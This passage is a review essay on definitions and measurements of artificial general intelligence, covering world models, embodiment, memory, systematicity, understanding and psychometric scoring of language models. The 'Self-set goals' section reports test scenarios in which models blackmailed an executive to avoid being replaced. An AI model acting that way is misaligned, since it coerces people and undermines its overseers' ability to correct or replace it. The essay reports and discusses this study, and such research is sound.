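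The roboticist Rodney Brooks denied in 1991 that intelligence requires such a model. He held that "the world is its own best model", so a robot can keep looking at the room instead of storing a map of it.

The term "world model" is ambiguous. According to *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026), people use it for video generators, learned simulators and much else. We should distinguish predicting an outcome, answering "what if" questions, and holding an internal representation. A printed tide table predicts high water at Dover very well, but nobody could use it to work out how the tides would change if the moon were closer. A physicist could calculate this from the law of gravity. An internal representation is something inside a system that stands for part of the world, as a blindfolded chess player's mental picture stands for the board.

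Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, showed that a network can predict very well without having learned the causes. They trained a transformer, the type of network behind most LLMs, on ten million simulated sequences of planetary positions. Its predictions for new solar systems were almost perfect. They then trained it a little further to output the gravitational force on each planet, and searched for the formula that best described its answers. They found a different nonsensical formula for each of five samples of solar systems. In one of these formulas, the force did not depend on distance.

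Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, traced this failure to a few design choices. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and given every bin an unrelated starting code, so the network had to learn which bins were next to each other. It learned this only roughly, and calculating gravity requires knowing distances. Liu and colleagues gave their network continuous coordinates instead, and added noise during training so that small errors would not compound. They also varied how much of the orbit's history the network could use. With a long history it fitted ellipses to the orbits, as Kepler did, and with a very short one it learned to represent forces, as Newton did.

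Liu and colleagues write that true intelligence relies on causal models of this sort. Kepler described the planets' orbits correctly decades before Newton explained them, but his own ideas about what moved the planets were wrong. Nobody doubts that he was generally intelligent, so general intelligence does not require the right causal model of every subject. Kepler did know a great deal about cause and effect in daily life, though, and it is much harder to imagine a generally intelligent person with no such knowledge.

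Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, proved that some of this knowledge is unavoidable. They consider an agent that receives goals made up of several steps. Suppose that pulling a lever sometimes opens a door. An examiner asks the agent to bring about one of two results, whichever it likes: that the door opens on at most 30 of 100 pulls, or that it opens on more than 30. A competent agent picks the likelier result. By changing the cutoff and watching where the agent switches, the examiner can estimate the probability that the lever works, without looking inside the agent. The error of such estimates is at most

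√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

Here P is the true probability, n is the largest number of steps in the goals the agent can handle, and δ (delta) measures how far the agent falls short of the best possible one. If δ is 0.5, the agent succeeds at least half as often as the best possible agent would. If P is also 0.5 and n is 101, the error is at most 0.1. Even a fairly unreliable agent must therefore behave in ways that roughly reflect how its surroundings work, provided it can pursue long goals. It may still be badly wrong about rare events. With the same δ and n, it could treat an event with a 1% chance as impossible.

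The theorem does not apply to an agent that pursues only the immediate result of its next action. Richens and colleagues prove that nobody could recover the probabilities from such an agent's choices. They also assume that the agent can see the whole state of its surroundings, which people never can. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the proof to partly hidden surroundings and to agents that act partly at random, although the models recovered from partly random agents are less accurate.

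This is a serious problem for Brooks's view, at least if general intelligence includes pursuing long and varied goals. It is also a problem for critics who accept that a machine can pursue such goals in some setting but deny that it has any model of that setting. However, the theorem concerns information that an examiner can extract from behaviour, and Richens and colleagues say clearly that it does not show that the agent uses a model to plan. The theorem would apply even to Ned Block's impossibly large table of replies, if the table contained good actions instead.

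Richens and colleagues point out that adapting to changed surroundings requires strictly more causal knowledge than pursuing new goals in the same surroundings. Suppose a lamp and a fan always come on together. An agent can pursue goals involving both without knowing whether one powers the other, but it needs to know this to predict whether unplugging the lamp will stop the fan.

Chen and colleagues use a less demanding test for a world model. In a passage quoted in Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, they count a system as having one if it can answer "what if" questions, whatever goes on inside it. This test is sensible because it requires only the ability that the original argument needed. Current language models can answer many everyday questions of this kind, such as whether milk would have gone off in the fridge. The planetary experiments are a reason not to assume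 they can do so in every field where they predict well. But those networks were trained only on orbits, so their failure is weak evidence about models trained on physics textbooks.

### A body

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus argued for decades that intelligence depends on being situated in the world, and Yann LeCun argues that language models lack interaction with physical things (both views are described in *Asymmetric Communication*, Fenoglio, 2026). In a version of the argument that does not assume a human body, general intelligence requires a body because it requires adjusting to feedback from one's surroundings, and only a system with a body can get such feedback.

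Chen and colleagues answer that people would call an alien intelligent even if it communicated only by radio, and would say the same of a brain kept alive in a vat. They also cite the physicist Stephen Hawking, who dealt with the world almost entirely through text and synthesised speech.

Hawking is a poor example because he had a body, as Will Conner objected in the comments at Daily Nous, and had many years of ordinary movement before his illness. Conner also objected that people might call the alien intelligent without calling it *generally* intelligent. This is possible, but the example is easy to strengthen. If, over several years of radio contact, the alien learned English, found mistakes in our physics and gave good advice about a strike at a car factory, it would be strange to say that its intelligence was not general.

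Feedback may well be necessary for coping with unfamiliar situations, but the argument is flawed because a body is only one way of getting it. The alien gets feedback from people, who reply to its messages and tell it when its advice fails. A program that writes code gets feedback from error messages.

People might still need a body to develop intelligence, but they don't seem to need to crawl or walk. Children with severe spinal muscular atrophy may never do either, yet they usually develop normal intelligence. These children can see, hear and feel, so their case does not show that a child could develop intelligence without senses. Even if senses are necessary for children, they may not be for machines, which acquire their abilities differently.

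Daniel Story, another commenter, raised a better objection. Chen and colleagues define a generally intelligent system as one that can do almost all the cognitive tasks that a person can. Controlling one's limbs arguably involves cognition, so they cannot dismiss it as a human peculiarity while using human tasks as their standard. At the Santa Fe Institute's *Looking at AGI through the lens of natural intelligence* (2026) meeting, Melanie Mitchell and the neuroscientist John Krakauer likewise treated acting in the physical world as one of many dimensions of human intelligence. A machine without a body cannot match people on this dimension, which matters a great deal for physical work such as repairing a boiler. But a machine's lack of some human abilities does not imply that it lacks general intelligence.

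Some weaknesses that seem to come from having no body also have other explanations. David Duffy, commenting at Daily Nous, quotes a 2025 paper that attributes language models' poor spatial reasoning to training mostly on a single type of data. If this is right, training on pictures and video might improve a model's spatial reasoning even if the model never moves anything.

### Self-set goals

Walter Quattrociocchi, Valerio Capraro and Marcus, in *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, include autonomous, goal-directed behaviour among the original standards for AGI. They say that current models lack persistent goals and depend on people to formulate their tasks. Conner argues that a generally intelligent system must form new goals when it meets a new situation and pursue them adaptively, and that language models are not generally intelligent because they do not do this.

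The standard hard case for the view that general intelligence requires independent goals is an oracle, a system that gives accurate answers only when someone asks. Such a system could be intelligent without ever starting a task on its own. Chen and colleagues compare present models to the Oracle of Delphi in this sense. They accept that these models do not form independent goals, and that even coding agents usually start work only when a user gives them a task.

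Conner thinks this argument is hasty, and he is right that the example assumes much of what it is supposed to show. The example is more persuasive if we distinguish the goal that starts a piece of work from the goals that come up along the way. Suppose someone asks the oracle how to stop a particular bridge from shaking. To answer, it may have to decide to find out the wind speeds, then notice that the shaking starts only when crowds cross, and switch to studying footsteps. An oracle that could not set itself such intermediate goals would fail at most unfamiliar problems. But nobody has shown that an oracle that can set them would do worse because the original question came from someone else, just as a consultant is no less intelligent for working only on clients' problems.

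The appeal to original standards is also weaker than it looks. Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus cite Legg and Hutter's definition, but there the environment supplies the reward, and the agent does not choose what to pursue. The agents in Richens and colleagues' theorem also receive their goals from outside.

Current systems sometimes act without being told to. In simulated office scenarios that Anthropic published in 2025, models from several developers sometimes blackmailed an executive who planned to replace them. One commenter at Daily Nous asked whether such cases count as the right sort of agency. They show that a model can adopt an aim that its user did not request, but the aim arose within a task that the testers had set up, and nothing suggests that it lasted beyond the test. People typically show initiative that lasts for years, which is useful in an employee but may be unwelcome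 in a machine.

### Lasting learning from experience

Developers usually stop changing a language model's internal connections before they release it. The model can still learn from examples in a conversation, called in-context learning, but it loses what it learned once that text is gone. For this reason, leading models scored zero for storing new memories on one AGI measure published in 2025. Critics argue that intelligence must extend to unfamiliar tasks, and that mastering such a task often takes weeks of accumulated experience. They conclude that a system that keeps nothing from one day to the next is not generally intelligent.

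Henry Molaison, known for most of his life as H.M., is the obvious test case for whether general intelligence requires the ability to remember new events. In 1953 a surgeon removed tissue from deep inside both of his temporal lobes to treat his epilepsy, and afterwards he forgot events soon after they happened. Milner, Corkin and Teuber (1968) examined him 14 years after the operation and found profound amnesia but above-average intelligence. *Compensating for Language Deficits in Amnesia I* gives his IQ as 116 at age 44 and 112 at 71–72. *Memory as Social Glue* describes another such patient, K.C., who lost nearly all of his hippocampus, which is important for forming memories, in a motorcycle accident. His overall intellectual ability, language and working memory remained intact.

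H.M. could still learn some things, so his case does not show that a mind with no lasting learning at all could be generally intelligent. He got better at tracing a star that he could see only in a mirror, though each day he had no memory of having done it before. According to MIT's *An unforgettable life*, he could also draw the floor plan of the house he moved to after his operation, which he had learned over several years. However, it is hard to see how mirror drawing or knowing a floor plan could account for his IQ. *Compensating for Language Deficits in Amnesia I* also reports that he had problems with language.

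A more important limitation is that an IQ test takes an hour or two and doesn't measure whether the person remembers what they learned last week. H.M.'s score shows that the reasoning it measures survived, but he could not have learned most new jobs over a few months, as an ordinary adult can. He had general intelligence if that means the ability to deal with an unfamiliar problem when it comes up, but had largely lost it if it includes getting better at a complicated job over a year. Most people would say that H.M. was an intelligent man with a terrible memory, which favours the narrower understanding. On that understanding, lasting learning is typical of people and extremely useful, but not necessary for general intelligence.

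H.M. had spent more than 25 years acquiring his knowledge before the operation, so his case does not show that a mind could become intelligent without lasting learning. A language model has also done a great deal of lasting learning by the time its training ends.

Notes can make up for some of what is missing. *Motor skill depends on knowledge of facts* points out that H.M. received spoken instructions each time he did the mirror drawing and could use them, though he later forgot them. A harness that saves a model's notes and returns them the next morning does something similar. Notes work well for facts, such as a client's address, but less well for skills that are hard to put into words, such as riding a bicycle.

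A related complaint is that models learn too slowly. Griffiths, Lake and colleagues (2025), in *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?*, cite estimates that people learn their language from 10 million to 100 million words, whereas developers routinely train models on trillions. Chen and colleagues reply that a chess master who needed ten years to learn is just as good as one who needed only one year. This is true of chess, but if both masters took up an unfamiliar game, we would expect the quicker learner to be ahead after a month, and general intelligence is supposed to cover unfamiliar games. Slow training therefore doesn't count against abilities a machine already has, but it can matter for what the machine could learn next.

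### Systematic recombination of concepts

Anyone who understands "Ann introduced Bill to Claire" also understands "Bill introduced Claire to Ann". In 1988 the philosopher Jerry Fodor and the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn based an argument on this observation, and *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Systematicity Challenge Still Stands* (Goodale and Mascarenhas, 2026) sets it out in detail. Human thought is systematic, meaning that people who can think some thoughts can also think others made from the same parts. A theory of the mind should explain why. Systems that work with symbols explain it because they represent the first sentence by combining separate symbols for introducing, Ann, Bill and Claire, and the same symbols can go in any order. Neural networks need not represent the parts separately, so they don't explain it. Fodor and Pylyshyn concluded that neural networks are at best an account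 of how the brain carries out symbolic thinking.

The conclusion is about explaining the human mind and does not rule out a network that behaves systematically. Goodale and Mascarenhas imagine a language with four sentences. A speaker could memorise all four and never make a mistake, but the memorised list would not explain why every speaker has exactly those four. *Behavioural vs. Representational Systematicity in End-to-End Models* (2025) also distinguishes systematic behaviour from systematic representation. For general intelligence, the behaviour matters more. A language with 1,000 nouns and 100 verbs has 100 million noun-verb-noun sentences. No one can learn them all separately, so any limited system that handles unfamiliar situations has to recombine what it knows to some extent.

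In *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network*, Lake and Baroni (2023) tried to show that a standard network can generalize systematically as well as people do. They invented small languages whose words stood for coloured circles or for operations on them, such as repeating a circle three times. Twenty-five people studied 14 examples and then tried to work out the meaning of 10 new phrases. Their answers were exactly right 80.7% of the time.

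The network practised on a long series of such languages, each with new rules, to learn how to learn them. Its best version got every phrase right when it always gave its most probable answer. When it instead picked answers at random according to their probabilities, it scored 82.4%, and some of its mistakes resembled people's. Some resemblance was to be expected, because Lake and Baroni had deliberately included human-like errors in its training, at about the rate that people made them. The researchers concluded that they had met Fodor and Pylyshyn's challenge.

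Goodale and Mascarenhas tested a version of the network that Lake and Baroni had trained only on correct answers, using 100 new phrases in the same type of language. The network got 51 of the phrases right and 25 wrong however the words and colours were assigned. On one phrase it was right 62% of the time when the new colour was green and 16% when it was yellow, though the colour should make no difference. It could learn words that meant "repeat two times" through "repeat eight times", which had occurred in its training, but not words for repeating once or nine times. When the researchers left "repeat four times" out of the training, the network could not reliably learn that rule either.

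These failures are damaging because they don't look like slips. A tired person may lose count at nine, but anyone who can repeat a circle twice can also draw it once. Goodale and Mascarenhas are confident that people would do better on the new phrases, which is a very reasonable assumption, but they did not test it.

The network was small and did only this task, so its results are weak evidence about large language models, for which the evidence is more favourable. Griffiths and colleagues, who include Lake, point out that such models can write a Shakespearean poem proving that there are infinitely many primes, a combination unlikely to have appeared in their training. Even with GPT-2, a weak model from 2019, about 67% of the sentences generated had a grammatical structure found nowhere in its training data. Griffiths and colleagues still see a gap between networks and people, since a misspelling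 or a change of tone can lead a model to answer a dangerous request that it would otherwise refuse. But they consider the gap smaller than ever, partly because people are not perfectly systematic either. *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Legacy* (2025) disagrees and holds that networks still lack human-like systematicity.

The usual tests can't easily show whether a large model can handle new combinations, because nobody outside the company that built it knows which ones it has already seen. *Evaluating Compositional Generalization in Transformers* (2026) instead trained networks on known sequences of operations and tested them on new ones. Some networks had to give the final answer at once, and others worked step by step. Both kinds did worse as the positions and pairings of operations in the test differed more from those in training. The paper concludes that many earlier successes of networks that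 answer at once may be due to how researchers built the benchmarks.

Any limited system therefore needs some ability to recombine concepts to have general intelligence. It doesn't need perfect systematicity, because the people in Lake and Baroni's experiment have general intelligence and were not perfectly systematic. Researchers disagree about how far current models can move from familiar combinations before they fail, and whether people would fail at the same point.

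### Understanding of meaning

The philosopher John Searle published the best-known argument about understanding in 1980. He imagined himself locked in a room with a rulebook in English. People outside pass in questions in Chinese, which he cannot read. He looks up the shapes in the rulebook, copies out the shapes it prescribes and passes them back. His answers are as good as a native speaker's, but he doesn't understand any Chinese.

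Searle argued that a computer running a program only handles symbols according to their shape, as he does in the room. If that is not enough for him to understand Chinese, it is not enough for a computer either. He concluded that no computer understands anything merely because it runs the right program.

The most common reply is that Searle is only one part of the system. The whole system, including the rulebook, might understand Chinese although he does not, just as a brain can understand English although no single neuron does. Searle answered that he could memorise the rulebook and work outdoors, and he would then be the whole system but still wouldn't understand Chinese. His answer isn't decisive, because a rulebook that produced such answers in Chinese would have to track who was speaking, what they wanted and what they had said earlier. No one could really memorise it, and our intuitions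 about someone who could are not very reliable. Still, the reply shows only that Searle's own ignorance of Chinese doesn't settle whether the system understands it.

Searle assumes that the room answers as well as a person. If such a room is possible, a system can understand nothing and still have every ability that a written conversation could reveal. The thought experiment therefore cannot show that broad ability requires understanding, and if anything suggests that broad ability does not require it. Searle's argument counts against intelligent machines only if understanding is part of what "intelligence" means, as many people think it is. The philosopher Tim Maudlin, commenting at Daily Nous, says that intelligence depends on how a system produces its answers, and that a large enough look-up table would not be intelligent at all.

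Another problem is how words get their meaning. Someone who looks up a Chinese word in a Chinese dictionary finds only more Chinese words. Stevan Harnad called this the symbol grounding problem, and many people take it to show that a model trained only on text cannot know what "cat" refers to. Many current models also take in pictures, which connects some words to something other than words. Searle had anticipated this, arguing that the signals from a camera would reach the man in the room as more symbols.

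In a recent experiment that Fenoglio discusses, Jack Lindsey of Anthropic inserted the internal pattern for a known concept into models' activity and measured how this affected what they reported about themselves. The models had a limited and very unreliable ability to notice such changes. This suggests that some of their statements about themselves depend on what is happening inside them and not just on how people talk, but it does not show that they understand those statements in Searle's sense.

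Fenoglio thinks no such experiment could show understanding. In his view, to mean something is to take on a commitment. Someone who says a bridge is safe has to give reasons if others ask, and bears the consequences if it collapses. People can take on commitments because others hold them to account. He argues that language models cannot do this, so the meaning of their output depends entirely on the people who read it. More capable models would not change this, although Fenoglio leaves open whether future institutions could enable machines to take on commitments.

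This is a plausible account of responsibility, and a good reason not to let a company blame its software for a collapsed bridge, but it is much less plausible as a condition on intelligence. If the alien on the radio sent the correct design for a bridge and explained why the old one fell, we would have no reason to doubt its intelligence just because it was too far away for anyone to hold it to account.

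## Scoring machines on tests of human mental abilities

Researchers who disagree about which abilities general intelligence requires can still ask whether a machine has the abilities people have. Psychologists have tested people's mental abilities for more than a century, and two groups have recently tried to adapt that work to machines. The two groups differ over which abilities to test and how to report the results, and some critics doubt that a test designed for people measures the same ability in a machine.

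### The Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory

When psychologists give a large group of people many different tests, some scores correlate more closely than others. People who do well on vocabulary tests, for example, tend to do especially well on general knowledge. Factor analysis is a statistical method that uses these correlations to infer a smaller number of underlying abilities. The Cattell–Horn–Carroll (CHC) theory, named after the psychologists Raymond Cattell, John Horn and John Carroll, arranges the results of many such analyses in three levels.

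The lowest level contains more than 80 narrow abilities, such as spatial scanning, which people use to find a path through a printed maze. The middle level contains broad abilities. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) reproduces the psychologist Kevin McGrew's list of 16, including fluid reasoning, short-term memory, visual processing, processing speed and smell. The top level is the general factor, a single dimension that accounts for much of the correlation among the tests. Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) write in *A Definition of AGI* that almost all the major intelligence tests given to one person at a time now follow the theory, explicitly or implicitly.

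Factor analysis works from differences between people, so it can't detect an ability that everyone in the sample has to the same degree. This limitation of the theory matters more for machines than for people. For example, nearly all adults know that a cup they have just put in a cupboard is still there. Test makers have no reason to ask about this, because the answers wouldn't show how adults differ, but a machine might get it wrong.

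### Ten domains and one total

Hendrycks and colleagues, who include McGrew, define AGI as AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and as strong as those of a well-educated adult. They took ten domains from the CHC broad abilities and gave each a maximum of 10 percentage points. They left out touch and movement to measure the mind rather than the quality of its sensors and actuators. They then scored GPT-4 (2023) and GPT-5 (2025).

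| Domain | A sample task | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Say what happens to a glass bottle dropped on concrete | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Find the typos in a passage | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Work out how many pens someone has after buying more | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Use a few clues to identify a person | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Put the nonsense words from a short list in alphabetical order | 2 | 4 |
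| Long-term memory storage | Recall what a conversation yesterday was about | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | List as many uses of a pencil as possible | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Recognise a shape after it has been rotated | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Say whether two made-up words rhyme | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Copy as much of a passage as possible in a minute | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | | **27%** | **57%** |

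Each domain's points come from narrower abilities. In on-the-spot reasoning, GPT-5 got full marks for deduction, planning and working out what other people know. It got half marks for induction and none for adaptation. The sample task for adaptation is the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, in which people are told only whether each choice was right and have to discover the rule for sorting the cards.

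Hendrycks and colleagues describe kinds of task rather than a fixed set of questions. Graders can therefore use the best tests available at the time, and a developer can't get a high score just by training a model on one published dataset. The disadvantage is that two graders can reach different totals for the same model.

The total also depends on how the mind is divided into domains. McGrew's list treats the storage and retrieval of long-term memories as a single broad ability, but here they are separate domains. If they were one domain, scored as the average of the two, GPT-5's total would be 61%. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* points out that psychologists developed CHC theory independently of any verdict about AI, but that adapting the tests and weighting the domains were choices made for AI, and it argues that researchers should disclose these choices. Hendrycks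 and colleagues disclose their weights and accept that other weights could be reasonable.

A score of 100% is a higher standard than the phrase "well-educated adult" suggests. Hendrycks and colleagues explain that it represents mastery of everything they test, not a college degree. One sample problem is to find the value of k that makes the integral of kxe^(−2x) from zero to infinity equal 1 (the answer is 4). Another task is to keep a musical beat. Many good lawyers couldn't solve the integral problem, and some of them couldn't do either task.

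The published scores are also out of date. In August 2026 the project website of Hendrycks and colleagues still listed scores only for GPT-4 and GPT-5. In *Do we already have AGI?*, the writer Benjamin Todd guessed that GPT-5.4 would do better with a suitable harness, especially on memory, but he highly doubted that it would reach 100% in every domain. OpenAI has released stronger models since then.

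Anyone scoring a current model would have to decide whether to give it credit for answers it finds in saved notes. Hendrycks and colleagues use the term "capability contortions" for using a model's strengths to cover up its weaknesses, such as giving it enormous amounts of earlier text to read because it can't store memories. They argue that this fails when a task requires weeks of accumulated context. But their sample questions are about things like yesterday's conversation or a film from last weekend, and a model that searched its notes might well answer them correctly. Burnell and colleagues, who prefer to test the whole system with its built-in tools, would presumably give it credit. The same behaviour could therefore earn no points from one grader and most of the ten points from another.

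### How the formula changes the total

If a system scores 100% in nine domains and 0% in the tenth, the arithmetic mean of its scores is 90%. The geometric mean, which is the tenth root of the ten scores multiplied together, is 0%. Hendrycks and colleagues use the arithmetic mean but warn that a system with a total of 90% and no long-term memory storage would be functionally impaired by a form of amnesia.

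Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, proposes a score that penalises such imbalance. It uses the generalised mean of the ten domain scores, s₁ to s₁₀:

M(p) = ((s₁^p + s₂^p + … + s₁₀^p) / 10)^(1/p)

When p is 1, this is the arithmetic mean. As p approaches 0 it becomes the geometric mean, and at −1 it is the harmonic mean, which punishes low scores even more. Fourati averages the results over all values of p from −1 to 1. Using an earlier version of the scores, in which GPT-5's total was 58%, this gives the following:

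| Model | Arithmetic mean | p = 0.5 | Geometric mean | Harmonic mean | Average over p |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 27% | 16% | 0% | 0% | 7% |
| GPT-5 | 58% | 50% | 16% | 0% | 24% |

GPT-5's geometric mean should be 0, since it scored 0 on memory storage. It is 16% because Fourati replaces zeros with a tiny positive number so that the formula still works. This makes the final score very sensitive to the worst domain. If GPT-5 had scored 1% on memory storage instead of 0, its arithmetic mean would have risen by a tenth of a point, but its penalised score would have risen from about 24% to about 36%. Nobody can grade memory to the nearest percentage point, so the penalised score is much less precise than it looks.

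Fourati argues that strengths should not make up for severe weaknesses because mental abilities depend on one another, as reasoning depends on working memory. This is a good reason to worry about the arithmetic mean. Fourati also notes that 24% is closer than 58% to GPT-5's results on ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract puzzles on which versions of the model scored about 10% and 18%. This is weak support, because the same model would have scored higher on easier puzzles.

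The strict penalty is also a problem when applied to people. Henry Molaison, who could hardly form new memories of events after his surgery, would probably have scored 0 on memory storage. The geometric mean would then have given him a total of 0, although his IQ was above average.

How heavily a formula should penalize a weak ability depends on what the system is for. If a system has to run a building project for six months, poor memory may limit everything else it does, so a harsh penalty makes sense. The same weakness doesn't matter to someone who wants help with a one-page letter.

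### Percentiles in place of a total

In the Google DeepMind framework of March 2026, Burnell and colleagues report a profile of ten separate results. They object that earlier measures, including the one by Hendrycks and colleagues, lack robust comparisons with human performance and don't cover the full breadth of human cognition.

Burnell and colleagues list eight basic faculties: perception, generation (producing text, speech or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (monitoring and controlling one's own thinking) and executive functions (such as planning and resisting impulses). Two further faculties, problem solving and social cognition, combine several of these. The list draws on experiments, brain imaging, studies of patients and other research, so it can include abilities that hardly differ between healthy adults.

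Testers would give the system many tasks for each faculty. The tasks should isolate particular abilities, vary in format and difficulty, and be held out so developers can't see them or train on them. A representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education would do the same tasks under the same conditions. The system's result for each faculty would be the percentage of these people it outperforms.

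A machine's score depends considerably on which faculties are tested. GPT-5 earned 29 of its 57 points for general knowledge, reading and writing, and mathematics. The DeepMind list treats knowledge of facts as just one part of memory, so a model that had read everything but learned nothing new would get less credit for its knowledge. The list does not count speed as a faculty, because speed depends partly on hardware and network connections, but Burnell and colleagues want testers to measure it separately.

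They say that a system below the human median on even one faculty has significant cognitive weaknesses. This is too harsh as a general rule, because few people are above the median on all ten faculties, so most adults would count as having significant weaknesses.

At the other end, they would want to further scrutinize even a system at the 99th percentile on all ten faculties. They considered requiring the system to match the best score in the sample, but the uncertainty of a maximum is hard to estimate because a single exceptional participant can change it.

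So far this is mostly a plan. Burnell and colleagues show profiles only for hypothetical systems, and they say good tests are particularly scarce for metacognition, attention, learning and social cognition.

An earlier Google DeepMind framework, Levels of AGI (2023), rated systems by how many tasks they could do and how well. As Todd describes it, a "competent" AGI performs at the 50th percentile of skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks, an "expert" AGI performs at the 90th, and a superintelligent one outperforms everyone. A 2025 update of the framework rated current systems only as "emerging" AGI, the level below competent.

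The two frameworks compare machines with different groups of people. A machine could translate Portuguese better than 95% of a representative sample of adults, most of whom speak no Portuguese, but worse than most professional translators. Todd prefers the comparison with skilled people because employers don't hire at random. That makes sense for predicting what a machine can do at work, but an ordinary adult doesn't need a translator's skill to be generally intelligent. The 2026 framework is also more specific about what to test than the earlier one, which refers to "a wide range" of tasks without specifying them.

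### Whether the same score means the same ability

Percentiles are useful only if the test measures the same ability in people and machines. Psychologists call this condition measurement invariance, and a simple equation explains it:

score = intercept + loading × ability + noise

The intercept is the average score of people with zero ability. The loading is how much the score rises with each unit of ability, and the noise is everything else that affects the score, such as lucky guesses.

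Suppose that on some reasoning test the intercept is 20 and the loading is 8 for people. For language models, which have seen many similar questions in training, the intercept is 60 and the loading is 2. Ignoring noise, a person with an ability of 5 scores 60. A model with the same ability scores 70, and a model with no reasoning ability scores 60. A ten-point improvement takes 1.25 extra units of ability in a person and 5 in a model.

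If only the intercepts differed, a ten-point improvement would mean the same in both groups, but a score of 60 would not. Lin (2026), in *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology*, therefore requires at least equal loadings and equal intercepts before anyone directly compares the scores of people and language models. For answers on a rating scale, the equivalent of equal intercepts is that people and models move from one answer to the next at the same level of the trait.

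Checking this is harder for machines than for people. A loading describes how scores change as ability changes, so researchers need results from many test-takers to estimate it, not just one model. *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead* (Sühr, Dorner and colleagues, 2026) notes that one public leaderboard lists about 4,500 models, but developers built many of them from a very small number of originals. Researchers also have not agreed on whether a model should count as one individual or as a population, since it can answer in the style of many different people.

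Sühr and colleagues conclude that researchers should stop treating scores on human tests as measurements of human traits in machines. They compare the practice to putting a heart-rate monitor on a robot arm, where a reading of 0 wouldn't mean that the robot is dead. Test makers choose and calibrate their questions for a particular group of people, and the questions may work differently outside that group. The trait itself may not apply to machines either. *The Shared Latent Structure of LLM Psychometric Responses* (2026) likewise suggests that the dimensions on which people differ may not transfer cleanly to language models.

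Benchmarks made for machines have a related problem. MMLU, a well-known test of academic knowledge, has 1,763 questions on law and 303 on chemistry. A developer could raise a model's average by training it on law, but Sühr and colleagues think it absurd to say that this would increase its general intelligence. They still accept benchmarks as a way to rank models and track progress. Rankings can be steadier than scores. In *GYROval*, Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues (2026) gave 20 models choices between defensible courses of action that reflect different cultural values. The models stayed in much the same order when the role or topic changed, though their scores could shift by more than 20% of the scale.

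This is a strong argument against reading a machine's IQ off a table made for people, but a weaker one against using human tests at all. A test can provide evidence of an ability without measuring it on a scale that people and machines share. If few systems without deductive ability could solve a set of new deduction problems, solving them is good evidence of deductive ability, whatever the intercepts are. Olawale Salaudeen of MIT co-wrote both this critique and *A Definition of AGI*, and the two are compatible if the domain scores are only rough evidence of what a system can do.

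### Evidence from personality and attitude tests

The most detailed evidence that human tests can work differently in machines comes from tests of personality and risk-taking. In *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026) gave 56 language models 29 tests, some questionnaires and some behavioural tasks such as choosing between lotteries. They compared the results with large human samples, including 20,993 people who had taken the same personality questionnaire.

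The method relies on items worded in opposite directions. An anxious person should agree with "I worry about things" and disagree with "I keep my cool", while someone who tends to agree with any statement will agree with both. The two kinds of item will therefore correlate negatively if real differences in anxiety dominate, and positively if differences in the tendency to agree dominate.

For neuroticism, the trait that includes anxiety, the correlation was −0.82 among people and +0.68 among models. In the simple statistical model that Meyer and colleagues use, the share of the variation due to response bias is (1 + correlation)/2, which gives 9% for people and 84% for models. Across the five personality traits, this share ranged from 9% to 16% for people and from 81% to 90% for models. Five of the models gave the same answer to every item on the questionnaire.

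The bias also made bad measurements look reliable. On instruments whose items were nearly all scored in the same direction, the models' answers were even more consistent with one another than people's were. On balanced instruments, this consistency fell to about zero. The behavioural tasks had the same problem, because a model that tends to choose the option labelled "B" appears risk-seeking if B is always the risky lottery. The ten proprietary models were less biased than the open ones, but still biased.

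A model's answers may not predict its behaviour, even when they are consistent. Jung, Lutz and colleagues (2025), in *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?*, gave 17 models established tests of sexism, racism and morality, then examined their behaviour in ordinary tasks, such as writing reference letters for men and women (for sexism) and recommending neighbourhoods to Black and white users (for racism). The test scores did not match the behaviour, and models that scored worse on sexism or racism sometimes behaved better in the corresponding task.

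These findings may not carry over to tests of ability. Meyer and colleagues studied only personality and risk, and say that other domains remain untested. A reasoning question also has a correct answer, unlike a personality item such as "I worry about things." A model that always picks B will therefore get only about a quarter of the marks on a four-option test where each option is correct equally often.

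But ability tests can show such effects too. On 1,000 questions whose correct answers were spread evenly over four options, an older model, LLaMA-30B, chose A 34.6% of the time and D only 15.8%, according to research that Didenko and colleagues review. In a more dramatic case that Lin cites, GPT-4's accuracy on a set of questions about people's false beliefs fell from 97.5% to 0% when an object was on a box instead of in it. Researchers therefore have to check how well each ability test works for machines, rather than assume that it works or that it fails as badly as the personality tests.

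### Using a profile for diagnosis

Defenders of ability testing can accept much of this and still find the tests useful. Hendrycks and colleagues say that their total could mislead, and recommend reporting the profile of scores with it. They compare a mind to an engine limited by its weakest parts. An engineer can see what to repair from a zero for memory storage, but not from the total of 57%.

Using these tests to diagnose a machine also requires less than using them to compare it with people. An engineer who wants to know whether a new memory system works can give the same tasks to the model with and without it. The engineer doesn't need the human average, but the tasks must still measure memory in both versions of the model.

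Burnell and colleagues likewise expect profiles to help explain failures in practical use. For example, a system that can't plan should struggle with long, multi-step tasks. They admit that researchers still need to establish how each faculty relates to real-world performance. If low planning scores correctly explain these failures, then among models with equal knowledge, those with better planning scores should complete more long tasks. If they don't, the planning test is probably measuring something else, or planning was not what held the models back.

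## What correlations between test scores show

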